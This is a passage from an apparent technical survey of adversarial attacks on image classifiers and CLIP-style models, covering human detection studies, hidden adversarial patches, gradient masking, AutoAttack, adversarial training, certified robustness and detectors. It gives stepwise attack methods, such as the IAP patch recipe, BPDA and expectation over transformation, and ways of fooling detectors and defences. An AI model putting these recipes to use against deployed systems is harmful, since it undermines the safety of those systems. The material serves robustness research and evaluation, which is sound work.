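Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings of individual altered pictures with 15 perceptual measures, including SSIM and LPIPS. None of the measures tracked human judgement reliably across all the attacks. TOPIQ, a newer measure based on a neural network, did best overall, with a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but no higher than 0.14 for the other four attacks.

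Noise in the ratings explains part of this. The 61 people in the Natural Color Fool study gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered pictures, fewer than two per picture, and no measure can closely predict an average of so few ratings. But the AdvPP pictures received about ten ratings each, and the best correlation there was still only 0.10. The result also concerns recolouring and redrawing, so it does not show that LPIPS ranks faint pixel noise equally badly.

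Measures that compare whole collections of pictures did worse. A combined score built mostly from such measures ranked Natural Color Fool first for image quality, although people found it the easiest attack to spot. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, was more useful. It flagged about 89% to 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks and wrongly flagged few real ones, but it caught only 29% of the AdvPP pictures. A cheap automated check of this kind can expose an obvious attack, but passing it does not show that people would be fooled. Most teams that want to make that claim can afford a full study with 50 people, which costs about £215 per attack.

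### How viewing conditions change the answer

Showing the altered picture beside the original makes the task easier. Under the same bell-curve assumption, viewers picking the altered picture from a pair are right more often than viewers judging single pictures, because they can compare the two impressions directly. For the viewers in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the predicted accuracy is 73% at 8/255 and 90% at 16/255. These predictions assume two unrelated photographs. People should do better with two versions of the same photograph, because they can also search for differences.

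Every participant in these studies knew that some pictures were altered, and no study included an unwarned group for comparison. People who come across an altered picture during other work would presumably notice less. How common altered pictures are also matters. Suppose an operator performs like the viewers in that study and checks a stream in which one picture in 1,000 has a perturbation of 16/255. The operator flags 42% of the altered pictures and 2% of the clean ones, so only about one flag in 49 is correct. At 8/255, about one flag in 250 is correct. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that untrained operators could identify the cause of most failures at 8/255. That may be true when someone is already investigating a suspicious result, but it is much less plausible for routine checking.

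The other pictures in a session also shift people's standards. In the first four studies by Fazlija and colleagues, real photographs received average ratings between 0.92 and 1.03. When shown among the more convincing AdvPP pictures, real photographs from the same collection averaged only 0.59. Seeing subtle fakes makes people suspicious of real photographs too, while seeing crude fakes may lead them to accept subtle ones as real.

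Participants typically spent about six seconds on each picture, and the faster ones tended to do better. This may be because people who find a task easy also finish it sooner. Participants took about 23 minutes on average in the two studies with the least obvious changes, compared with 18 or 19 in the other four. Researchers would have to control viewing time to determine whether it affects how well people notice the changes.

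### Perturbations that sway people

Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations on people in 2018. They flashed each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes when the picture carried a perturbation computed to fool a group of neural networks than when it carried the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same norm and a similar texture, so added noise alone does not explain the difference. The budget was 32/255, large enough for people to see the change on a screen given enough time. The experiment therefore shows that a perturbation can mislead people who only glimpse a picture, but not that they would fail to notice the perturbation.

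In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran, Elsayed and colleagues came closer to showing that perturbations can influence people without being noticed. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither did. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

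A preference of this kind is a much weaker effect than a classifier's mistake. The viewers had to choose one of the two pictures, so they could have leaned slightly toward one and all still have named the object correctly. The preference does show that people's failure to see a change doesn't mean the change has no effect on them. Asking viewers only whether a picture looks altered therefore cannot establish that they are unaffected.

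### Patches, where the attacker gives up invisibility

In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a deliberately conspicuous pattern that an attacker computes once and places in many pictures. People see the patch and still recognise the rest of the scene, so the attack relies on nobody checking, or on viewers taking the patch for a sticker.

A visible patch can have a stronger effect than a faint perturbation of the whole picture because its pixels can take any value. An 84×84 patch covers 14% of a 224×224 picture and contains 21,168 values. If each value is equally likely to need raising or lowering, it can move 127.5 steps on average, so the whole patch allows about 2.7 million steps. A budget of 8/255 over the entire picture allows 1.2 million. By the linear argument, the patch can therefore raise the target's score more than twice as much if the gradients inside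 it are of average size, and by even more if the attacker places it where the classifier is more sensitive.

Dutta and Zhang tried to keep this strength while hiding the patch. Their method, IAP, works on one photograph at a time:

1. Map the regions that contribute most to the model's current label, and divide the value at each pixel by the visual sensitivity from the formula above.
2. Slide a window over the result and choose the position with the highest total. The best spot matters to the classifier and has enough texture to hide changes.
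3. Start from the photograph's own pixels at that spot, and lower a loss that rewards the target class, penalises the true class, and penalises each pixel change in proportion to its visual sensitivity.
4. Average the gradient over the three colour channels and scale each pixel's channels by a common factor, so that its brightness changes but its hue does not.
5. Stop when the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, or after 1,000 rounds.

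The table compares patches of 84×84 pixels on ImageNet photographs, with "toaster" as the target. "Masked PGD" is PGD confined to the patch with a budget of 16/255. The LPIPS scores cover only the patch area, and a lower score means the patch is closer to the original pixels.

| Patch | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: LPIPS | Swin-B transformer: success | Swin-B transformer: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
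| Brown and colleagues | 99.1% | 0.74 | 97.9% | 0.77 |
| Masked PGD | 97.8% | 0.24 | 70.5% | 0.20 |
| IAP | 99.5% | 0.12 | 99.4% | 0.07 |

Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning looked at 20 pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture beside an altered one. Half of the altered pictures came from IAP and half from masked PGD. For each pair, they could answer "left is adversarial", "right is adversarial", "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". They picked out the altered picture in 94.5% of the masked PGD pairs and in 4.2% of the IAP pairs.

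The difference is far too large to be chance, and these were informed viewers with the original in front of them. But 4.2% understates what they could see. People who guess between left and right are correct half the time, so a score this low means that they nearly always chose another answer, mostly "both look clean", which someone with a faint suspicion could also choose. People may also have learned to expect something cruder from the obvious masked PGD patches in the same session. Forcing them to choose left or right would show whether they could detect any trace of the change.

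Viewers detected the baseline, masked PGD at 16/255, in 94.5% of pairs. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, viewers flagged only 42% of pictures with the same budget spread over the whole image. Seeing the original alongside must have helped the first group, and the border between the noisy square and its clean surroundings probably did too. The human test of IAP did not include a comparison with the patch by Brown and colleagues, though the result would hardly have been in doubt.

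IAP's patches are fainter on some classifiers than on others. On VGG-16, their average LPIPS score was 0.23, almost the same as masked PGD's score on ResNet-50. If LPIPS reflects what people see, they might notice some of these patches. Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that individual pixels can also look unnaturally bright or dark beside their neighbours, because the method updates each pixel without taking the surrounding ones into account.

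An attacker who hides the patch cannot reuse it in other pictures. The pattern by Brown and colleagues works in many pictures because it does not depend on what surrounds it. An IAP patch consists of one photograph's own pixels, slightly brightened and darkened, so it would look out of place anywhere else. The attacker has to compute a new patch for every picture, which took about 19 seconds per picture for the Swin-B transformer on a data-centre graphics processor.

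## Testing classifiers that were built to resist

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far had no defence against adversarial examples. Attacks often fail against classifiers that do have one, and the tester has to work out why. The classifier may resist every perturbation within the budget, or the attack may have missed perturbations that would fool it. The measured accuracy is the same high figure in either case. Over the past decade, researchers have re-tested dozens of published defences and found that much of the reported robustness came from weak attacks.

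### Why an attack can fail against a weak model

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | accuracy is still falling when the attack stops | add steps until accuracy levels off |
| Bad step size | few pixel values reach the edge of the budget, or the loss jumps up and down | try several sizes, or use Auto-PGD |
| Saturated loss | many gradient entries are exactly zero | compute the loss from the logits |
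| Randomness in the defence | the same picture gives a different gradient each time | average the gradient over many runs |
| Gradient masking | an attack that uses no gradients does better | replace the misleading step when computing the gradient |

Saturation can make a model look robust. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any of the model's labels, but the photograph with logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for ostrich then gets a "dog" probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is then zero, so PGD leaves the picture unchanged. Defensive distillation, an early defence, had much the same effect, and Carlini and Wagner broke it with losses computed from the logits.

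A model's gradients are masked when they mislead attacks even though adversarial examples still exist. Suppose the developer of the four-pixel classifier adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. All four pixels start at 0.5, so a change of 0.04 disappears in the rounding, and the defence stops the attack that worked before. With ε = 0.06, the signed pattern takes the pixels to 0.56 and 0.44. These round to 0.6 and 0.4, and the score rises from −0.05 to +0.09. Without the rounding, it would have reached only +0.034, so the defence makes the classifier weaker at this ε.

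PGD started from a zero perturbation fails against a classifier with a rounding step. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so every gradient entry is zero, the pixels never move, and the classifier seems robust at any perturbation budget. The attacker can get around this by rounding as usual on the forward pass and treating the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged on the backward pass. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this method in 2018 as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Here it restores the original gradient, and the attack succeeds.

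Some defences crop, resize or add noise to each picture at random. A gradient computed for one crop may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Randomness also makes success harder to define. If an altered picture gets the wrong label in 30% of draws, a test that classifies it once will usually record the attack as a failure, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong label. A system that takes a majority vote over many draws would nearly always label the same picture correctly. The tester therefore has to use the same procedure as the deployed system.

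### Checks for a broken test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends comparisons whose outcome a tester can predict:

- More steps or restarts should never raise the measured accuracy, provided that the attack keeps the most damaging perturbation it has found.
- A larger budget should never raise it either. An unlimited budget should bring it to zero, because the attacker can then replace the photograph with one of another object.
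- Many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a query-only attack.
- Random perturbations within the budget should not fool the model on images that withstood the gradient attack.

A failed check suggests that the attack was run badly or that the gradients are masked. The rounding defence fails the unlimited-budget check because PGD never changes a pixel. Passing every check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because an attack can improve steadily with more steps and still miss the best perturbations.

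A more direct measure is the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC), which compares a perturbation with the best one under the linear approximation. For an L∞ budget it is

ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) − g·δ,

where g is the gradient at the altered image. It is zero when every pixel has moved as far as it can in the direction its gradient indicates. A large value means that the attack stopped too early or that the gradient keeps changing direction. A gradient of zero also gives a value of zero, so FOSC alone will not reveal a saturated loss.

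*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with a software framework for testing, uses FOSC to screen models before running slower attacks. The framework was right about 92% of the configurations it flagged for gradient masking. That percentage does not show how many masked models it fails to flag, which a tester would also need to know.

A test can also overstate an attack's success, most simply by counting images that the model already got wrong before the attack as successes. Running the whole test once with a perturbation budget of zero reveals this mistake, because the fooling rate must then be zero and robust accuracy must equal ordinary accuracy.

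Other false successes come from invalid pixel values or from perturbations too small to survive rounding. The tester can catch these errors by saving each altered image as an ordinary file, reloading it, measuring its distance from the original and running it through the complete system.

### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers would not have to tune an attack for every defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

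- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which stays the same when a model multiplies all its logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which changes square regions of the picture at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

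Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, in all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Fixed settings also make results comparable, because developers can no longer choose a step size that suits their own defence. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a separate list for each dataset, norm and budget.

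A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to an unusual defence. RobustBench is therefore intended for models that give the same answer every time and do not run an optimisation while classifying. AutoAttack can also miss perturbations on ordinary models, for example when a loss has two terms and the gradient of one far outweighs that of the other. Talluri reports that the Margin Decomposition attack, designed for this problem, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

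### What re-testing did to published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh in part, mainly with BPDA and averaging over random draws.

TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training whose loss adds a penalty when the model's predictions for an image and its perturbed copy differ. In work from 2025 that Talluri reviews, Li and co-authors showed that TRADES can also mask gradients, depending on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. A developer who uses TRADES can therefore get a model that looks more robust than it is.

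Diffusion purification seemed more promising because it tries to remove the perturbation. The defender adds random noise to the picture to drown out the perturbation, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and classifies the cleaned picture. A proper attack computes a gradient through every one of those steps, but earlier tests used approximate gradients and tried too few random draws. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults in 2025, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a separate evaluation, DiffHammer. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws per image in future tests.

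These results show that every component placed in front of a classifier makes the correct gradient harder to compute, and that an attack that fails because its gradient is wrong looks the same as one that fails because the classifier is robust. They do not show that purification can never work.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has survived re-testing better than any other approach. It looks for parameters w that make the loss small on the worst perturbed version of each training image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write this as a min–max problem, which in the notation used here is

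minimise over w the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Finding the exact maximum would be too slow, so the developer approximates it with PGD:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and use PGD to find a damaging perturbation for each image.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.
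4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations against the updated model.

With seven steps of PGD, each training update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. If the attack in step 2 is weak, the model may learn to defeat only that attack, for instance by masking its gradients. The networks can also overfit, so that they are less robust on new images than on the training images.

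Adversarial training changes which pixels a linear classifier relies on. Suppose one pixel is on average 5 steps brighter than the midpoint in photographs of dogs and 5 steps darker in photographs of cats. The pixel helps to predict the class, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift it by 8 steps and reverse the link, so the pixel is a non-robust feature. Adversarial training therefore pushes its weight towards zero and keeps the pixels whose difference between classes is too large for the attacker to undo. A classifier that gives up thousands of these weak but useful clues loses some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

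*PRBench* compares 229 models on both adversarial perturbations and random ones. In most cases, adversarial training improved resistance to both. Methods designed for random perturbations gave higher accuracy on clean images but less protection against adversarial perturbations.

### How robust the best models are, and at what cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the robust models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The table covers 98 models for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. The gaps are differences in accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

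| | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust model: clean accuracy | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Most robust model: robust accuracy | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Its gap to the best undefended model | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| Average gap to the best undefended model | 12.0 | 17.9 |
| Average gap to an undefended model of the same or a similar design | 7.6 | 8.5 |

Classifiers have become more robust since 2017, when the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. But an attacker can still make the best model misclassify about one in five of the CIFAR-10 pictures it would otherwise get right, and a similar share of ImageNet pictures with half the perturbation budget. The newest model Bunzel found on RobustBench dates from 2024, so unlisted models may have done better since.

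The comparison with the best undefended model exaggerates how much robustness lowers accuracy. The ImageNet record of 91.0% belongs to CoCa, a very large model that Google trained on billions of extra images. The same 91.0% appears in the comparison meant to exclude models with extra training data. Bunzel acknowledges that the label used to filter the models may be unreliable.

Comparing models of the same design is fairer. All 30 ImageNet comparisons do this, and the defended models lose an average of 8.5 points of accuracy, which raises errors by nearly half, from about 18 to 27 per 100 pictures. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the comparisons pair models of similar design, but counting just the exact matches moves the average gap only from 7.6 to 7.9 points. Even the exact matches mix training recipes, because Bunzel took the figures for undefended models from published sources and did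 not retrain the models.

The loss of clean accuracy varies with the task. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.1% and a robust accuracy of 44.8%. On CIFAR-10 under an L2 budget of 0.5, the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 95.5%, which matches that of an undefended network of similar design, and a robust accuracy of 87.3%. Whether a loss of several points is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur, since the model makes the extra mistakes on ordinary pictures every day.

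All these figures apply to one norm and one budget. MultiRobustBench tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and Talluri reports that their accuracy under the worst combination was below random guessing. That result depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks were, but it shows that a ranking at 8/255 is a poor guide to how models perform against an attacker who isn't bound by that limit.

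### Perturbations that start to resemble the target

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that perturbations look different when the attacker computes them on adversarially trained networks. They followed the gradient far beyond the perturbation limit used in training. The altered pictures took on recognisable features of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but still looked like the originals with added noise when it was an ordinary one.

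The linear example suggests why. If training has removed the weights on faint clues, the input gradient is made up of the remaining weights, which mark the pixels where dogs and cats differ clearly. An attacker who follows that gradient draws something cat-like. Similarly, a deep network trained this way relies less on non-robust features, so the attacker has to alter features that people can see too.

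A gradient with recognisable structure is some evidence that the model is not simply masking it. This structure also limits how large a perturbation budget makes sense. Once a perturbation makes an image look convincingly like a cat, people may agree with the label "cat", and the image is no longer a clear example of a mistake. The usual budgets are still some way below this limit, because many successful attacks on adversarially trained networks exploit the network-specific flaws that Crawford and colleagues found, which need not look like anything recognisable.

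### Certified robustness

An attack can prove that an adversarial perturbation exists, but ruling one out requires a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the label.

For a linear classifier the proof takes one line. An L∞ budget of ε can raise the four-pixel classifier's score by at most 1.4ε, so no perturbation with ε below about 0.036 can change the label. For a neural network, a verifier can work out the lowest and highest value that each unit could take if every pixel varied within the budget, layer by layer. If the score of the current class stays above all the others even in the worst case, the image is certified. The ranges grow wider than necessary at each layer, because the verifier treats the units as if they could all reach their extremes together. It may therefore fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. For a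 given model and budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

A large gap between the two measurable ends means that the attack, the verifier or both could be improved.

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed into a practical method in 2019, scales better to large networks. The system classifies many copies of the picture with different random noise and returns the label that wins most often. Moving the original picture slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the winning label's share can change only by a limited amount. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

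R = σ · z(p)

can change the result, where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

A certified L2 radius of 0.64 is useful but small. In tests by Paniagua and colleagues, perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.61 were enough to make ResNet-50 assign a chosen label, so the radius would cover many attacks of that kind. But changing every value of a 224×224 colour picture by half a step out of 255 exceeds the radius, so the certificate gives no guarantee against an attacker with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Adding noise with σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of about 128 steps, also makes the pictures much harder to classify.

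The guarantee has other limits:

- It applies to the smoothed system, so the underlying network used alone has no such protection.
- The developer estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.
- It guarantees that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images with a correct label and a large enough radius.
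- It does not cover changes outside the stated norm and budget, such as patches or recolouring.

The verifier that produces the proof also has to be free of programming errors. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of tests that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Repairing pictures for CLIP

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for a large model such as CLIP, and it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Many recent defences instead leave the encoders unchanged and try to repair each picture as it arrives. The short survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) concludes that these training-free defences perform better than adversarial fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on perturbed pictures. Its comparison uses ten steps of PGD at only 1/255. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the training-free defence TTC kept 65.8% accuracy,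 against 55.5% and 50.7% for the fine-tuned models TeCoA and FARE.

Test-time counterattack (TTC) adds its own small perturbation to the picture, chosen to move the picture's embedding as far as possible from where the attacker left it. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tested TTC on the same dataset. TTC kept 78.8% accuracy against a single-step attack at 1/255 but only 26.3% against a 100-step attack at 4/255. The survey's weak attack therefore could not have revealed this weakness.

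Kim and Um propose a stronger version called MAC. It makes a second view of the image with slight random changes, counterattacks both views, and averages the results. It also measures how much each view's embedding shifts under further random changes, and counterattacks more strongly where the shift is large. The table shows average accuracy over ten datasets, with attacks limited to 4/255.

| Attack | Plain CLIP | CLIP with MAC |
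|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.1% | 47.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, computed on plain CLIP | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| DI²-FGSM | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Attack computed through MAC with BPDA | 0.0% | 17.5% |

MAC keeps 17.5% against an attacker who knows about it, well under half of the headline figure. Two other results were already reasons to doubt that figure. AutoAttack did less damage than plain PGD, which should not happen when both target the complete system. DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the picture during the attack so that the perturbation survives such changes, was enough to remove most of MAC's protection. Kim and Um deserve credit for including the adaptive attack, but they designed it against MAC only. R-TPT, a rival defence, kept 36.2% in the same test, but this does not show how R-TPT would do against an attacker who knew about it.

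Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that removing fine detail hardly changes CLIP's embedding of an ordinary photograph but greatly changes its embedding of an attacked one. Their defence, CSR, compares a picture's embedding with that of a smoothed copy. If the similarity is at least 0.85, CSR passes the picture on unchanged. Otherwise, it adjusts the picture in three small steps, moving its embedding towards that of the smoothed copy and away from its starting point.

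On six general datasets, the paper reports an accuracy of 66.4% under "AutoAttack" at 4/255, against 78.7% on clean pictures. The attack was Auto-PGD alone, without Square Attack, the component that masked gradients cannot affect. Several results suggest that it was also far from the worst case:

- On scene photographs, CSR was right on 43.8% of pictures attacked with PGD and 39.8% of clean ones. A real attacker could always submit the clean picture, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.
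- On ImageNet, targeted attacks left an accuracy of 45% to 47%, while attacks that pushed the picture away from its correct caption left 60%. Insisting on a target normally makes an attack less damaging.
- The fine-tuned models TeCoA and FARE lost little more than one percentage point each on the general datasets, keeping about 65%. At the same budget, Kim and Um measured averages of 13% and 7% for them on five datasets, four of which are among those six.

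The most likely explanation is that Nie and colleagues computed the perturbations on plain CLIP and tested every model on the same altered pictures. They suggest that CSR can do better on attacked pictures because the perturbation contains information about the decision boundary. An untargeted attack uses the correct label to choose the direction of the perturbation, so a defence that reverses the perturbation can recover some information about that label. An attacker who knew about CSR would not leave this information in the perturbation.

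The attack objectives in the paper include CLIP's encoders but none of CSR's own steps. An attacker who knew the defence could add a penalty that keeps the similarity above 0.85, and CSR would then leave the picture unchanged. This might be difficult, because Nie and colleagues found that an attack restricted to coarse patterns needs a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as an attack on fine detail does at 2/255. But staying above a threshold is a looser restriction, and nobody has yet measured how much it would weaken an attack. An attack that changes the colours of the whole picture already gets past CSR, reducing accuracy to 3.7%, compared with 2.2% for plain CLIP.

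### Detectors

A detector flags suspicious images but does not correct their labels. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors by designing attacks that accounted for them, and Borji later got past a detector based on internal features by adding a small penalty to the attack. A new detector therefore needs a test in which the attacker tries to fool both the classifier and the detector at once.

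Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) did not run such a test in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. Their detector, A⁴D, uses CLIP to guard other classifiers. It measures how similar a picture is to ten captions, such as "An image with noise", and combines the results into one score, with weights set from 200 clean pictures. They report the AUC, the chance that an altered picture scores higher than a clean one; guessing would give 50%. For four classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC was between 83% and 99.8% against FGSM, AutoAttack and two kinds of repeated sign steps at 8/255, but only 63% to 86% against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

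Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from the last two attacks follow the edges in the picture, so they look less like noise. The perturbations may also be fainter, because both attacks look for the smallest change that works. Either way, the detector does worst against attackers who change the picture less than they are allowed to, even when they are not trying to avoid detection. Attackers who are trying can start easily, because CLIP's weights are public and the detector's score has a gradient with respect to every pixel. The claim that A⁴D needs no knowledge of attacks is also slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the captions by how well they separated clean and attacked pictures.

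*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) proposes a simpler score that needs no neural network. The score is the total squared difference between neighbouring pixels, suitably weighted, divided by the total squared brightness. Fine noise raises this ratio, while a smooth change of the same size hardly affects it. On a photograph of peppers at 16/255, FGSM raised the ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its original value, and PGD to between 1.9 and 2.2 times.

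A single photograph is not enough to estimate how often the detector would flag clean pictures. Gravel, grass and fur also have large differences between neighbouring pixels, so a threshold low enough to catch PGD on the peppers might flag many ordinary scenes. Corbino concedes that an attacker who includes the ratio in the loss could bring it close to its normal value, and expects this to require a larger budget or lower the success rate. The paper does not measure either effect.

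## Altered images, cameras and models the attacker cannot inspect

In most of the tests so far, the classifier received the exact pixel values the attacker computed. Outside such tests, software usually rounds, resizes and compresses a picture before a classifier receives it, and printing and photographing the picture changes it much more. The attacker may also have to compute the perturbation on one model and use it against another. All of these can weaken a perturbation, but by very different amounts.

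### What processing does to a perturbation

Rounding to 8 bits moves each value by at most half a step, or 0.5/255. This has little effect on a PGD perturbation of 8/255, but it can undo a minimum-size attack. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted perturbations for Inception v3 had an average L2 norm of 0.32. If a perturbation of that size were spread evenly, it would change each value by 0.16 steps and rounding would remove it entirely. The real perturbations are uneven, so only the larger changes remain after rounding.

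Shrinking a picture to half its width and height typically replaces each block of four pixels with their average. If the perturbation raises all four by 8 steps, the average also rises by 8, but if it raises two by 8 and lowers the other two by 8, the changes cancel. Shrinking therefore removes the perturbation's fine patterns and keeps its coarse ones.

Cropping and enlarging a picture also moves the adversarial pattern relative to the squares a vision transformer divides the picture into. Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients for pairs of overlapping crops on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For a vision transformer, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the total area the two crops covered. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed much more consistent. Networks can also learn to ignore such changes. Adversarial examples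 made for these networks tend to survive the changes, as most did in tests by Crawford and colleagues.

JPEG compression describes each 8×8 block of pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave. At quality 75, a common setting, the standard table for brightness rounds the coarsest waves to multiples of about 5 to 8 and the finest to multiples of about 50. Randomly adding or subtracting 8 brightness levels at each pixel typically changes every wave's strength by about 8. Rounding leaves most of that change in the coarsest waves but removes it from the finest waves in smooth areas, where their strengths start near zero.

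Zhao and colleagues measured how compression affects the success rate of targeted perturbations of 16/255 on three older commercial models that describe pictures. Compression at quality 75 lowered the rate from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. On Claude 3.7 the rate went from 67% to 68%, which is not a meaningful change with 100 pictures. Perturbations as large as 16/255 can be weakened considerably and still work, so these results are weak evidence about perturbations of 4/255. Purification with a diffusion model, a deliberate defence, cut all three rates to 6–8% at its stronger setting.

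Converting an image to grey usually replaces each pixel's three colour values with 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A perturbation that adds 8 steps to all three channels raises the grey value by 8. One that adds 8 to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green lowers it by only about 1.4.

In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to match a caption, then measured how greying affected their CLIP score, the similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the caption. Greying cut the altered pictures' scores by an average of 63.2% and the originals' by 8.5%. By those averages, an altered picture with a score of 0.66 would fall to about 0.24, while an ordinary picture with a good caption might go from 0.30 to 0.27.

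Chen and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies heavily on colour. But the attack never had to work on a grey picture, so the drop may only mean that the perturbation fitted the colour version closely. The loss only kept pixel values within a set range, so the changes to the pictures could be large.

A detector built on this effect flags a picture if converting it to greyscale lowers its score by more than both a fixed amount and a fixed fraction. It classified 91% of the pictures correctly, but the researchers adjusted both thresholds to fit the scores they observed, apparently without a separate test set. They argue that an attacker would struggle to keep the score high in both colour and greyscale, but they did not test such an attack. They concede that the detector may fail when altered and original pictures have similar scores.

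### Optimising for many alterations

An attacker who expects a picture to change can include the changes in the optimisation. For this purpose, Anish Athalye and colleagues developed expectation over transformation, the averaging method that also works against randomised defences. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), which applies the idea to sound, gives their objective. In the notation used here, with A for a random alteration and t for the target class, it is

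minimise over δ the average over A of [ L(A(x + δ), t) + c · ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖ ].

The alterations can include enlarging, shrinking, rotating or brightening the image and adding noise. At each step, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws of these alterations. Averaging K independent draws divides the variance of the gradient estimate by K, but takes about K times as much computation as a single draw.

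The second term, weighted by c, limits how different the picture looks. It compares the original and perturbed images after the alteration, so detail that a camera would blur away adds little to the penalty.

Making a pattern robust to alterations usually makes it more visible, as the four-pixel classifier shows. Suppose the picture may be shifted by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front. All four pixels start at 0.5, so the shift alone changes nothing. Without a shift, the pattern (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε) raises the score by 1.4ε. The shift turns it into (−ε, +ε, −ε, +ε), which lowers the score by the same amount.

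A pattern that works in both positions needs ε above 0.225, or about 57 steps out of 255, compared with just over 9 steps when the position was fixed. At ε = 0.23, the pattern (+0.23, +0.23, −0.128, −0.23) gives a score of about +0.001 in either position.

The example exaggerates the increase because its neighbouring weights all have opposite signs. But each alteration the pattern must work under adds a condition, so the smallest perturbation that meets them all can only stay the same size or grow. An attacker who only needs the pattern to work well on average can ignore the hardest alterations and keep it fainter.

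### In front of a camera

The best-known early test, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), used an office printer and a phone. The researchers printed clean and altered pictures side by side, photographed the sheets, and cropped out each picture automatically using printed QR codes. They worked in normal indoor lighting and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, without carefully controlling the light, angle or distance.

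*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* concludes that these prints seem to work only in limited settings, directly in front of the camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, states that printed pictures can fool classifiers under different lighting and orientations. The 2016 set-up can't support a claim that broad because it did not include steep angles or extreme lighting.

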